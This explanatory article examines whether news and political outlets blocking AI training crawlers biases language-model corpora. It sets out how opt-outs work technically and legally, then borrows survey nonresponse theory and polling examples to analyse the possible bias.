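# Do opt-outs by news and political outlets bias what language models learn?

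## How does news text get into a training corpus, and how is it kept out?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, learn from an enormous body of text called a training corpus. Much of that text comes from the public web, and news sites are among the largest sources. Since 2023, many news and political outlets have opted out, meaning they have told AI companies not to collect their pages for training. Tobitt reported in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (2026) that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites were refusing at least one training crawler by January 2026.

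The outlets that opt out differ from those that do not. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports that reputable news sites turn AI crawlers away far more often than misinformation sites do. A model trained on the remaining text might therefore know less about some subjects or lean towards one side on political ones, and it is unclear whether its developers could correct for this. Survey statisticians face a similar problem, because people who refuse to answer a poll may hold different views from people who answer it. Applying their methods to web text requires knowing what an opt-out removes, and that depends on how an article reaches a corpus.

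### From web page to model

A news article enters the supply of training text when a crawler, a program that automatically fetches web pages, downloads a copy. The most important crawler for this purpose is CCBot, run by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has stored hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. Common Crawl releases a new batch roughly every month, and anyone can download its archives. The large AI companies also run their own training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, and don't share what they collect.

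A raw crawl is full of menus, adverts, duplicates and spam, so dataset builders clean it up before training. The company Hugging Face derived FineWeb, a widely used English dataset, from Common Crawl, and its companion FineWeb-2 covers more than 1,800 languages. Software extracts the words of the election article from the surrounding page, checks them against quality rules and removes near-copies. Hugging Face and other builders have also made smaller datasets by filtering FineWeb again. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu, for instance, uses a classifier to select educational content, and its stricter version keeps about a tenth of FineWeb. An election report could easily pass the general filters and fail this one, so news can be missing from a corpus even when its publisher hasn't opted out.

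The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting each next token. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes this in unusual detail for Apertus, an openly documented Swiss model. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens in five stages, with stricter quality filters and more mathematics and code towards the end.

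Post-training comes next and uses far less text. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then train it to prefer some answers over others. The Apertus team used a separate procedure for controversial topics at this stage. A model's political lean can therefore come from post-training as well as from web text, which makes it hard to attribute a lean to newspapers missing from the corpus.

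### How an outlet opts out

The usual method is a few lines in robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on a website that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. The convention dates from the mid-1990s, when its main purpose was to stop crawlers from overloading servers. A newspaper that wants to stay out of training corpora but remain visible in ChatGPT's search results might publish this:

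```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site. The newspaper blocks GPTBot and CCBot from all of it because they collect text for training and archiving. It allows OAI-SearchBot because that crawler builds the index for OpenAI's search engine. Another OpenAI crawler, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when someone asks the chatbot a question. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that a page fetched this way can still end up in training data if the company later trains on its chat logs.

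Publishers use these distinctions. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey of about 500 publishers by a technical standards body for the news media, found that 38.1% blocked GPTBot but only 20.0% blocked OAI-SearchBot. However, a publisher that names crawlers one by one can only block those it knows about. Of the publishers that blocked GPTBot, 14% had not blocked ClaudeBot. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) sampled the wider web and found that 64.1% of robots.txt files contained only general rules for all crawlers.

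Google's opt-out name, Google-Extended, has no crawler of its own. Google's ordinary search crawler fetches the page either way, and the Google-Extended entry in robots.txt controls whether Google may use the text for its Gemini models. The entry does not keep articles out of the AI summaries above Google's search results. Tobitt notes that a publisher would have to leave Google Search altogether to avoid those summaries.

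The last group in the example uses a new name, `__usage_ai-training`, which Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic employee, proposed on 30 October 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards. It is meant as a single name for the purpose of training, whichever crawler collects the text. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to support it, but Sasson reported in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (2026) that those first three did not yet do so at the start of November. A general rule for all crawlers does not trigger it, so publishers have to add it explicitly. The companies also mean slightly different things by it. Rijo reported in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (2026) that Google will apply it to the pages Gemini consults while answering, as well as to training. Microsoft will stop treating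 two older page tags as opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so a publisher that relies on those tags and does nothing will lose its opt-out there.

Publishers can also refuse AI training through many other signals. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large part of the web, introduced a robots.txt line that reads `Content-Signal: ai-train=no`. The TDM Reservation Protocol, designed with European copyright law in mind, lets publishers state their refusal in a separate file or in the page itself. Few publishers use this protocol. In the IPTC survey, only 4% of those that blocked GPTBot had the separate file.

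A publisher may not have chosen its site's opt-out signal. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million websites in five Central European countries and traced each opt-out to whoever had set it. Default settings of web platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15% to 78% of opt-outs, depending on the country. Most of the sites behind the highest figures are online shops, so these defaults probably matter less for large newspapers, which run their own websites, than for small ones on a hosted platform.

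Websites can also refuse the use of their text in their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited the websites behind C4, an older corpus built from Common Crawl, and found that terms of service restricted the use of 45% of its tokens, while robots.txt fully restricted only about 5%. A site's terms and its robots.txt often contradicted each other. Most crawlers cannot interpret legal prose, so in practice these refusals keep little text out.

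All of these are requests that a crawler can ignore. To enforce an opt-out, a publisher can block crawlers at the network level, usually through a service such as Cloudflare that sits between the site and its visitors. The service recognises a crawler by its name, address or behaviour and returns an error, a puzzle or fake content. Blocking is stronger than robots.txt, but Liu and colleagues found that the lists of blocked crawlers were incomplete, and that blocking could not stop training by Google, since Google has no separate training crawler to block.

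### Do crawlers comply?

Liu and colleagues tested this on their own websites, recording which crawlers visited and whether they obeyed. GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's training crawler all obeyed, but Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. Several other crawlers never visited, so the test could not measure their compliance. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite an earlier study that found only "moderate compliance", though some of the violations came from spoofing, where an unrelated program uses the name of a well-known crawler.

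Lawenda's data give indirect evidence that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, skips sites that block it. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 2.75% of the sites missing from Common Crawl's recent lists blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35% of the sites on them.

In these tests, a site owner can see a crawler arrive, but not what a company later does with a page it fetched for another purpose. An outsider therefore cannot check from server logs whether Google honours Google-Extended. The same will be true of the new shared signal wherever a company also fetches pages for search. Nor do the logs show whether a company bought text from a third party that scraped it. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the best-known training crawlers from the largest Western companies mostly stay away when a publisher names them.

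### What force does an opt-out have in law?

In the European Union, opt-outs have some legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of digital text, unless the rightholder has opted out by expressly reserving that use. For online content, Article 4(3) gives "machine-readable means" as an example of how to do so. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

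What counts as an effective opt-out is still in dispute. In a 2024 case about a news monitoring service, an Amsterdam court ruled that a robots.txt file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not enough to opt out. The EU's Court of Justice has yet to rule on training. The first generative AI case to reach it is a Hungarian publisher's suit against Google. On 3 November 2026, the Court's adviser in that case, Szpunar (2026), recommended in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that it decline the questions about training, since nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He also gave provisional answers, saying that Article 4 usually covers training and that robots.txt and Google-Extended are both suitable ways to opt out, according to the summary by Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*. The opinion does not bind the judges. Germany's Federal Court of Justice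 is due to rule on 17 December 2026 in a related case, a photographer's suit over an image dataset, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

The United States has no equivalent of Article 4(3). Longpre and colleagues say robots.txt is not legally enforceable, though they think terms of service may give publishers some basis for a claim. Whether training infringes copyright depends on fair use, a defence that American courts weigh case by case. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted that defence for training on books, in suits against Anthropic and Meta, and neither ruling depended on an opt-out. An American publisher's robots.txt file works mainly because the large companies have chosen to follow it.

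### Why the outlet does not vanish

Suppose the newspaper that published the 2019 election article blocks every training crawler in August 2023. Common Crawl stops collecting the newspaper's new articles, but the 2019 article is already in the archive and in any dataset built from that archive.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, also keeps copies of old web pages in its Wayback Machine, and publishers have begun to worry that AI companies will collect articles there that they can no longer collect directly. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit the Archive's access to their pages, according to Nieman Lab's *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026). So far this is a precaution, as no publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had taken its articles from the Archive.

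Copies of news articles also appear on other websites. News agencies sell the same report to hundreds of outlets, aggregators repost articles, and bloggers and forum users quote them at length. A robots.txt file covers only its own site, so if a newspaper disallows crawlers, they can still collect its election story from a site that reprints it and allows crawling. How much text gets into a corpus this way has to be measured.

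Licences restore access to news text, but only for the company that holds the licence. Axel Springer, the German publisher of Politico and the right-leaning tabloid *Bild*, agreed in December 2023 to let OpenAI train on its journalism. News Corp, whose titles include *The Wall Street Journal* and the conservative *New York Post*, gave OpenAI access to its current and archived articles in May 2024. *The New York Times*, which has a liberal editorial page, was suing OpenAI when it licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025 for uses that include training. Both the *Post* and the *Times* were among the outlets that blocked every AI crawler in the January 2026 count that Tobitt reported. A developer that relies on Common Crawl gets new articles from neither, but OpenAI can get them from the *Post* and Amazon can get them from the *Times*, so models do not all have the same gap in their data.

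Some publishers that had opted out lifted their blocks in 2024, according to Zhao and Berman's *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2026). Liu and colleagues suspect that licensing deals explain such reversals. Losing readers may be another reason, since Zhao and Berman estimated that large publishers' weekly visits fell by about 7% in the six weeks after they started blocking.

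### Applying an opt-out to the past

Most developers who respect opt-outs do so only when crawling. The Apertus team also applied them retroactively. They took the million English and million non-English web domains that contributed the most text to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and downloaded the robots.txt file, as it stood in January 2025, for every site they could still reach. If the file blocked AI crawlers from some content, they deleted that content from the whole collection, which goes back to 2013. This method would remove the election article, which an ordinary opt-out would leave in place.

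The procedure removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the multilingual ones. But the team treated a site with no available robots.txt file as permitting use, did not check domains below the top million, and could not remove text copied to other sites. Text from outlets that opted out after January 2025 also stayed in.

The choice between the two methods matters more for bias than it would seem from those percentages. Opt-outs applied at crawl time leave a corpus with an outlet's older journalism and little of its recent work, so a model may learn how the outlet covered the 2019 election but not the 2024 one. Retroactive removal takes out the older articles as well, and with them most of the direct record of how the outlet reports.

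## When does missing data bias an estimate?

In polling, the counterpart of an opt-out is nonresponse, which is now the norm. The Week's *The trouble with polling* cites a Pew Research Center estimate that only 6% of the people polling firms call respond, down from nearly 50% in the 1970s and 1980s. Because a poll's accuracy depends on who answers, a poll with such a low response rate can still be accurate, and a much higher rate doesn't rule out large errors.

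### How answers go missing

Suppose a pollster calls 6,000 randomly chosen voters to learn what share of the electorate supports a candidate. Y is a voter's opinion, 1 for support and 0 for opposition. X is the set of traits the pollster already knows about all 6,000 voters, such as age, education and region. R is 1 if the voter responds and 0 if not. Every voter has a Y, but the pollster learns it only when R is 1.

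In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin classified missing data by what the probability of responding depends on. Statisticians write this probability as P(R = 1 | X, Y), where the bar means "given".

If a computer fault wiped a random tenth of the interviews, the lost answers would be missing completely at random. Every answer had the same chance of surviving:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1)

The surviving answers are just a smaller random sample, so their average is off only by chance.

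Now suppose that graduates answer twice as often as other voters, but that opinion makes no difference within either group. A graduate who supports the candidate is exactly as likely to pick up the phone as a graduate who doesn't. These answers are missing at random, because the probability depends only on traits the pollster knows:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

The name is confusing, since response here is far from random in the everyday sense.

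Finally, suppose that supporters distrust pollsters and hang up more often than opponents of the same age, education and region. Then the probability of responding still depends on Y after the pollster accounts for X. This is called non-ignorable missingness, or missing not at random.

Which case applies depends on what the pollster knows. Suppose distrust is the only reason supporters hang up. If the pollster had a measure of every voter's distrust, that measure would become part of X, and the answers lost to those same refusals would be missing at random.

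The term "ignorable" has an exact meaning. A pollster can estimate opinions from X and the recorded answers, without modelling why some answers are missing, if two conditions hold. The answers must be missing at random, and the unknown quantities that govern opinions must be separate from those that govern response. To see why, take a voter who didn't answer. The probability of that refusal is a sum over the opinions (y) the voter might hold:

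P(R = 0 | X) = Σ P(Y = y | X) × P(R = 0 | X, Y = y)

If answers are missing at random, the last term is the same for both opinions, so it factors out of the sum and the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The refusal then carries no information about the voter's opinion. If the last term differs between supporters and opponents, the refusal is evidence about opinion, and an analysis that ignores it will usually be biased.

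The condition about separate quantities matters less. If each town has some unknown level of political trust that sets both its support for the candidate and its response rate, then its response rate is a clue to its support. Ignoring that clue loses information but doesn't by itself bias the estimate.

### How large is the bias?

Give each voter a probability of responding, p. In a large poll, each opinion counts in proportion to its holder's p, so the respondents' average comes out close to E(pY) / E(p), where E means the average over all voters. The bias is the difference between this and the true average, E(Y):

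E(pY) / E(p) − E(Y) = [E(pY) − E(p)E(Y)] / E(p) = Cov(p, Y) / E(p)

The numerator is the covariance of p and Y, which is positive if supporters are more likely to respond than opponents and negative if they are less likely. The denominator is the average response probability. If p and Y are unrelated, the covariance is zero and so is the bias, no matter how few people respond.

Suppose that half of the 6,000 voters support the candidate, and that 8% of supporters and 10% of opponents answer. The pollster hears from 240 supporters and 300 opponents, so the poll shows 44.4% support, which is 5.6 percentage points too low. The formula gives the same bias. E(pY) is 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04, and E(p)E(Y) is 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045, so the covariance is −0.005. Dividing by E(p), which is 0.09, gives −5.6 percentage points.

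A higher response rate would not necessarily reduce the bias. If supporters answered at 80% and opponents at 100%, the poll would still show 44.4%, because the ratio between the two rates is unchanged. If the rates instead rose to 89% and 91%, keeping the two-point gap, the poll would show 49.4%.

Whether the pollster can correct the error depends on why supporters answered less often. Suppose that graduates make up half the list and a third of them support the candidate, while two thirds of the other voters do. Graduates answer at 12% and the others at 6%, whatever their opinion. This produces the same overall rates of 8% and 10%, but the answers are missing at random given education. The pollster hears from 360 graduates, a third of them supporters, and from 180 other voters, two thirds of them supporters. These shares match the true support in each group, and the overall estimate is too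 low only because graduates make up two thirds of the respondents but half of the electorate. Counting each non-graduate twice, the simplest form of reweighting, brings the estimate back to 50%. This would fail if supporters were less willing to answer than opponents with the same education.

### Why more answers do not remove the bias

Calling more people doesn't help either. At the rates above, calling 600 voters yields about 54 answers. The 95% margin of error is more than 13 points, so the interval runs from about 31% to 58% and includes the true figure. Calling 600,000 voters yields 54,000 answers and cuts the margin to 0.4 points, but the estimate is still 44.4%, so the interval now excludes the true figure. Meng (2018) named this growing confidence in a wrong answer the Big Data Paradox in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

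Meng also derived an exact expression for the error. It starts from the bias formula but uses R, whether each person actually responded, in place of the probability p. The error of the respondents' average is then Cov(R, Y) / f, where f is the share of the whole population that the dataset records. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Substituting these gives:

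error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

The first factor, ρ, measures how selective the response was, as the correlation between responding and the answer. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. The middle factor depends on how much of the population is in the dataset and is zero only when everyone is included. The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of Y, or how much people's answers differ. If every voter held the same opinion, σ would be zero and a single answer would be enough.

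If the 6,000 voters on the pollster's list were the entire population, ρ would be −0.035, the middle factor 3.18 and σ 0.5. Their product would be the same −5.6 points. The identity needs no assumption about probability, but it requires that people answer truthfully.

The identity also shows why small random samples work so well. Random selection keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N for a population of N people. For the roughly 140 million Americans who voted in 2016, that is about 0.00008. When people choose whether to respond, ρ need not be that small. The error is then ρ × √(N − 1) times that of a random sample of the same size, so for a given ρ, this ratio grows with the population.

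Meng considers a hypothetical pool of polls covering 1% of eligible American voters in 2016, about 2.3 million people. If the correlation ρ between responding and supporting a candidate were −0.005, the pool would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. The correlation is that close to zero only because so few people are in the pool. In a tied race, it would mean that 0.95% of the candidate's supporters and 1.05% of everyone else responded, and the pool would show the candidate at 47.5%.

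Large datasets still have some advantage if they cover most of the population. Meng compared administrative records covering 80% of a population with a survey that sampled 1% of it and had a 60% response rate. The records give the better estimate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. If the records cover only half the population, that threshold drops to about 13.

### Three surveys of vaccination

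Researchers can rarely calculate ρ, because that requires knowing the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States was an exception, since the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

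| Survey | Answers | Error in mid-May 2021 | Main traits used for weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points | Age, gender, state |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points | Age, sex, race, education, state, household size |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 4.2 points | Age, gender, race, education, region, income and, in some waves, party |

The smallest survey was the most accurate. Its 95% confidence interval contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves, while Delphi–Facebook's intervals were so narrow that they had almost no chance of containing it. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 a week of Delphi–Facebook answers estimated national uptake about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. Errors in the CDC's count could change these figures somewhat, but even if the count was off by 5%, Delphi–Facebook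 would still have been wrong by at least 14 percentage points.

Better weighting could have fixed part of the Delphi–Facebook error. Even after weighting, the survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 points, and these people were less likely to have had a dose. But Household Pulse weighted on education and race and was still far off. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave using only age and gender, to imitate Delphi–Facebook's weighting. This made the estimate only one point worse, leaving it 2 points too high, while Delphi–Facebook's was 11 points too high.

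Recruitment probably explains much of the remaining gap. Axios–Ipsos used a panel recruited by post from a list of addresses, and the panel's operator gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. Delphi–Facebook could reach only Facebook users, and Household Pulse only households for which the Census Bureau had an email address or mobile number. Vaccinated people may also have been more willing to answer than unvaccinated people of the same age, race and education, which would make the missing data non-ignorable. Bradley and colleagues suspected that political partisanship was involved, but neither large survey asked about it.

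The Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), objected in *Big data, big problems* that this was the wrong test. Replying to a draft of the paper, they said they had built the survey to detect local outbreaks and track changes, which a stable bias doesn't prevent. In their simulations, a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did on 27 March 2021, one of its worst days, and 15,000 to 20,000 a week by that summer. They also noted that ρ, as calculated here, includes the effect of any false answers as well as selective response.

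Both criticisms are fair, and the first follows from the identity, because ρ is specific to one question asked of one dataset. A survey that estimates a national average poorly can still rank states well. But the Delphi–Facebook error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Bradley and colleagues point out that this could happen even if nobody's willingness to respond changed. Early in 2021, eligibility rules largely determined who was vaccinated. Once everyone was eligible, vaccination became a choice, and the people who chose it may have been the same people who tend to answer surveys.

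Studies in other countries found similar errors. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the Facebook survey overestimated first doses by 37 points on average, while a survey about a tenth of its size overestimated them by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with official figures and found a median error of 9.8 points. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the CDC figure.

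### Did Trump supporters avoid the polls?

American election polls underestimated Donald Trump's support in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Literary Hub's *How pollsters got the 2016 election so wrong* describes a common explanation for the 2016 error, which is that some polls had too few white voters without college degrees, who lean Republican. If that was the whole problem, answers were missing at random given race and education, and better weighting would have fixed it.

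Weighting by education became more common after 2016, but the polls underestimated Trump again in 2020. The final averages got Joe Biden's share almost exactly right and put Trump's about three points too low, according to Brookings' *The polls underestimated Trump's support again*. The polling firm SSRS says a popular hypothesis afterwards was that Trump supporters were less likely to respond than other people with the same demographic traits. That would be non-ignorable missingness, at least for a pollster who knows only demographics.

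The most direct evidence comes from the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey. Tyler and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Are Surveys Struggling to Estimate Vote Shares* that Trump supporters were less likely to respond to the 2020 survey, and less likely to finish it if they did. The survey was expensive and had a response rate of 36.7%, according to the survey company Verasight, so the problem isn't limited to cheap polls with very low response rates.

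Meng's identity provides a second line of evidence, because the true vote share is known after an election and ρ can then be calculated for each state. Meng did this for a 2016 survey of 64,600 people. ρ was scattered around zero for Clinton voters, but for Trump voters it was negative in almost every state and averaged close to −0.005. The errors for Trump, measured in standard errors, also grew with the size of the state's electorate at nearly the rate the identity implies for a constant ρ, which would not happen if the errors were due to chance.

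*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis on the 2024 edition of the same survey. Among confirmed voters, ρ for Trump averaged −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. The 4,222 answers from Texas were only as accurate as a random sample of about 19. Subtracting the bias implied by the 2016 correlation cut the typical state error in 2024 from 13 points to 5, so the selection seems fairly persistent.

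Neither analysis proves that the missingness was non-ignorable, because both used unweighted answers, so their values of ρ include any correlation that weighting by education or party could have removed. The 2024 survey had matched its respondents to American adults on traits such as gender and race, which makes a purely demographic explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The survey's final weights eliminated most of the error for Trump, but the survey's designers had used the election result to calculate those weights.

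In *Polling at a Crossroads*, Bailey (2024) analysed a survey that randomly varied a factor affecting who responded, which makes it possible to detect a link between opinion and willingness to answer. He found that non-ignorable nonresponse on presidential support differed by region and party, so a single national correction for "missing Trump voters" could be wrong in some places.

The polling errors have several rival explanations. One is that "shy" Trump voters took part but hid their preference, which would make their answers false rather than missing. *The shy respondent and propensity to participate in surveys* reports that tests of this theory after 2016 found little support for it. The polling profession also rejected it in its own review of the 2020 polls, but considered it plausible that Trump supporters were less likely to take part at all. Some of the error could also come from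 undecided voters who chose Trump late, or from wrong guesses about who would vote.

The pandemic may have contributed in 2020. The Cato Institute suggested that Democrats were easier to reach because they stayed home more, and that their party may have lowered its turnout by canvassing less. These causes can't explain 2016 or 2024.

Low trust in institutions could explain the polling errors in all three elections if it makes people both more likely to vote for Trump and less likely to talk to pollsters. Trussler notes in *Advanced Topics in Weighting* that pollsters cannot weight on trust because they don't know how much of it the electorate has. They can weight on how people voted last time, which Trussler thinks is probably enough to keep election polls reasonably accurate. Bailey is less sure. In *Why Election Polling Has Become Less Reliable*, Bailey told Scientific American that people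 who voted for Trump in 2020 but have tired of him might stop answering polls, and that weighting on past votes would then use the Trump voters who still answer to represent the disillusioned ones.

General distrust is also hard to reconcile with the midterm polls. *Measuring and incorporating resentment origins of non-response bias in polling data* (2026) points out that polls did not show the same problem in those years. The paper proposes that a group of voters who favour right-wing nationalist candidates also avoids polls. If these voters mostly stay at home when Trump isn't on the ballot, missing them would make midterm polls only slightly less accurate.

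Recent nonresponse was likely non-ignorable for pollsters who weighted only on demographics, but the evidence is much less clear for those who also weighted on party and past vote.

### Why the answers alone cannot settle it

Election results and vaccine counts come from outside the survey, and without them the pollster could not tell whether the estimate was biased. In the earlier example, 540 of the 6,000 voters answered, and half of the voters on the list were graduates. The table shows two electorates that would have produced exactly those answers.

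| Group | Answered | Electorate A: voters | Electorate A: response rate | Electorate B: voters | Electorate B: response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, support | 120 | 1,000 | 12% | 1,500 | 8% |
| Graduates, oppose | 240 | 2,000 | 12% | 1,500 | 16% |
| Others, support | 120 | 2,000 | 6% | 2,400 | 5% |
| Others, oppose | 60 | 1,000 | 6% | 600 | 10% |
| True support | | 50% | | 65% | |

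In electorate A, supporters and opponents with the same education are equally likely to respond, so the answers are missing at random and reweighting gives the correct 50%. In electorate B, supporters answer at half the rate of opponents with the same education. Reweighting again gives 50%, but true support is 65%. The pollster sees only the "answered" column and the number of graduates on the list, which are identical in both cases. Calling more voters would not help the pollster tell the two electorates apart.

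Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proved in 2008 that for any model in which missingness is non-ignorable, there is another in which the data are missing at random and which fits the observed data equally well. They constructed the second model by keeping everything the original implies about the observed answers and assuming that people who didn't answer resemble those with the same known traits who did. The two models differ only in what they imply about the missing answers, so no statistical test on the observed data can distinguish them.

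Meng also concluded that ρ cannot be calculated from the sample. Everyone in a sample has responded, so there are no non-respondents to compare them with. If the sample did reveal ρ, anyone could calculate the poll's error and subtract it.

The data can still rule out the simplest case, in which answers are missing completely at random. In the example, two thirds of the respondents are graduates, compared with half of the list. But choosing between missing at random and non-ignorable missingness takes outside knowledge. Wang, Xu and colleagues say in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) that researchers have to justify the choice from context and their knowledge of the subject.

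Researchers can also make stronger assumptions about how opinion affects response, or collect new information by following up some of the people who refused. If they assume nothing about non-respondents, they can conclude very little. In the example, true support could be anywhere from 4% to 95%. In *Accounting for Nonresponse in Election Polls*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) propose that pollsters report a total margin of error that allows for nonresponse. Chooi notes that, by their measure, a poll with a stated margin of about 3 points had a total margin of about 49.

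Pollsters usually assume much more than that, and they can eventually check their estimate of the vote against the election result. The same polls also ask about immigration, taxes and trust in the courts, and for most of those questions there will never be an official count to check against.

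## How does the theory of missing data apply to withheld web text?

A developer who trains a model on news has the same problem as a pollster, but with missing articles instead of missing voters. The developer can read the articles a crawler collected and usually knows something about the outlets that refused, but has no official count of what all the articles say. Researchers have described training text in survey terms before. *Recalibrating the Compass* (2025), for example, treats the dominance of educated, affluent English speakers online as coverage bias, the error that results when a survey's list leaves people out. An opt-out is closer to nonresponse, because the crawler could reach the publisher but the publisher refused.

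The terms carry over like this:

| Term | In a poll | In a training corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A voter | An article |
| Y | The voter's opinion | What the article says |
| X | Age, education, region | What the developer knows without reading the article, such as the outlet's size and rating, the language and the date |
| R | 1 if the voter responds | 1 if the article is in the corpus |

Y could stand for an article's whole text, but bias is easier to define for one feature at a time. For coverage of a proposed tax cut, let Y be 1 if an article leads with the cost to the public budget and 0 if it leads with the promised economic growth.

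Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, applied Rubin's three types of missingness to text. They compared languages using translations of the same sentences, but some translations were missing. If a translator skips a sentence because the original is difficult, the translation is missing at random, because the gap depends on the original, which researchers can still read. If someone deletes a finished translation because of how it turned out, the missingness is non-ignorable. Withheld news is harder to handle because researchers have no original to consult.

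Articles also go missing in clusters, because an outlet usually makes one decision for its whole site. In the data behind *Is Misinformation More Open?*, reputable news sites blocked 98.4% of the AI crawlers they named from every page. A corpus that lacks 50,000 articles may therefore reflect only a few dozen decisions, and a single large newspaper can change the makeup of the corpus by reversing its decision.

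### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Without opt-outs, a corpus would contain 1,000 articles about the tax cut, 600 from politically neutral outlets and 400 from right-leaning outlets. The neutral outlets withhold 58% of their articles and the right-leaning outlets withhold 4.1%. That leaves 252 articles from neutral outlets and about 384 from right-leaning outlets, so the neutral outlets' share falls from 60% to 39.6%.

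This result depends only on the ratio of the two groups' survival rates. Group 1 keeps 42% of its articles and group 2 keeps 95.9%, a ratio of 0.44. The opt-outs therefore reduce the number of group 1 articles for every group 2 article from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.44, or about 0.66.

The two withholding rates come from *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, which found that 58.0% of neutral outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones blocked GPTBot in 2025. The example applies these shares of outlets to articles, which assumes that, within each group, the outlets that opt out publish as many articles as the others. It also assumes that an opt-out removes every article, including copies in older archives, on other sites or available through a licence. The 60/40 split is invented, and the example leaves out left-leaning outlets.

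The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If the outlets in group 1 that opted out were the larger ones and published 75% of the group's articles, the group's share would fall to 28%. If half of the withheld articles in both groups reached the corpus through copies, it would fall only to 52%.

### Missing from what?

A pollster's target population is usually obvious, since an election poll is about the people who will vote, but a language model developer has to choose among several reasonable ones.

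The broadest population a corpus could represent is all text on the web. No corpus comes close to covering it, since even Common Crawl collects only a fraction. Few developers would want a representative sample anyway, because it would include spam.

Another candidate is the text that people read. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* moves toward this by studying the million most visited sites, which account for 95% of page loads in Google Chrome. When text is weighted by how much it is read, a national newspaper counts for far more than a blog with the same number of pages. Busier sites also block GPTBot more often, so opt-outs probably remove a larger share of what people read than of what is online.

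A developer could instead compare the corpus with the one that would exist if nobody had opted out. This isolates the effect of opt-outs, but the corpus without opt-outs would have its own skews, and restoring every withheld article would bring them back. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that C4, the older Common Crawl dataset, leaned heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news such as *The New York Times*.

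The last candidate is a balanced body of reporting, in which each side of a dispute gets a fair share of the coverage. Someone has to decide what the sides are and what share is fair. Equal space may be sensible in a dispute over a tax cut, but few people would want it on whether vaccines cause autism.

The choice of target can change whether opt-outs count as biasing a corpus. The table uses the corpus from the worked example and, again, invented target shares.

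| Target population | Group 1's share of the target | Error before opt-outs (share 60%) | Error after opt-outs (share 39.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus without opt-outs | 60% | None | 20.4 points too low |
| Text people read | 75% | 15 points too low | 35.4 points too low |
| Balanced reporting | 50% | 10 points too high | 10.4 points too low |
| All web text | 40% | 20 points too high | 0.4 points too low |

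The opt-outs leave the corpus about as far from the balanced target as it was before, but in the other direction. If the target is all web text instead, they happen to cancel an existing skew. Comparing the corpus with and without opt-outs is the right way to measure how much they change it. That comparison can't show whether the change is harmful, because harm depends on what the developer thinks the corpus should represent.

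### What a model learns from the remaining text

Selection can change what a corpus's articles from a given kind of outlet say, as well as how common each kind of outlet is in the corpus.

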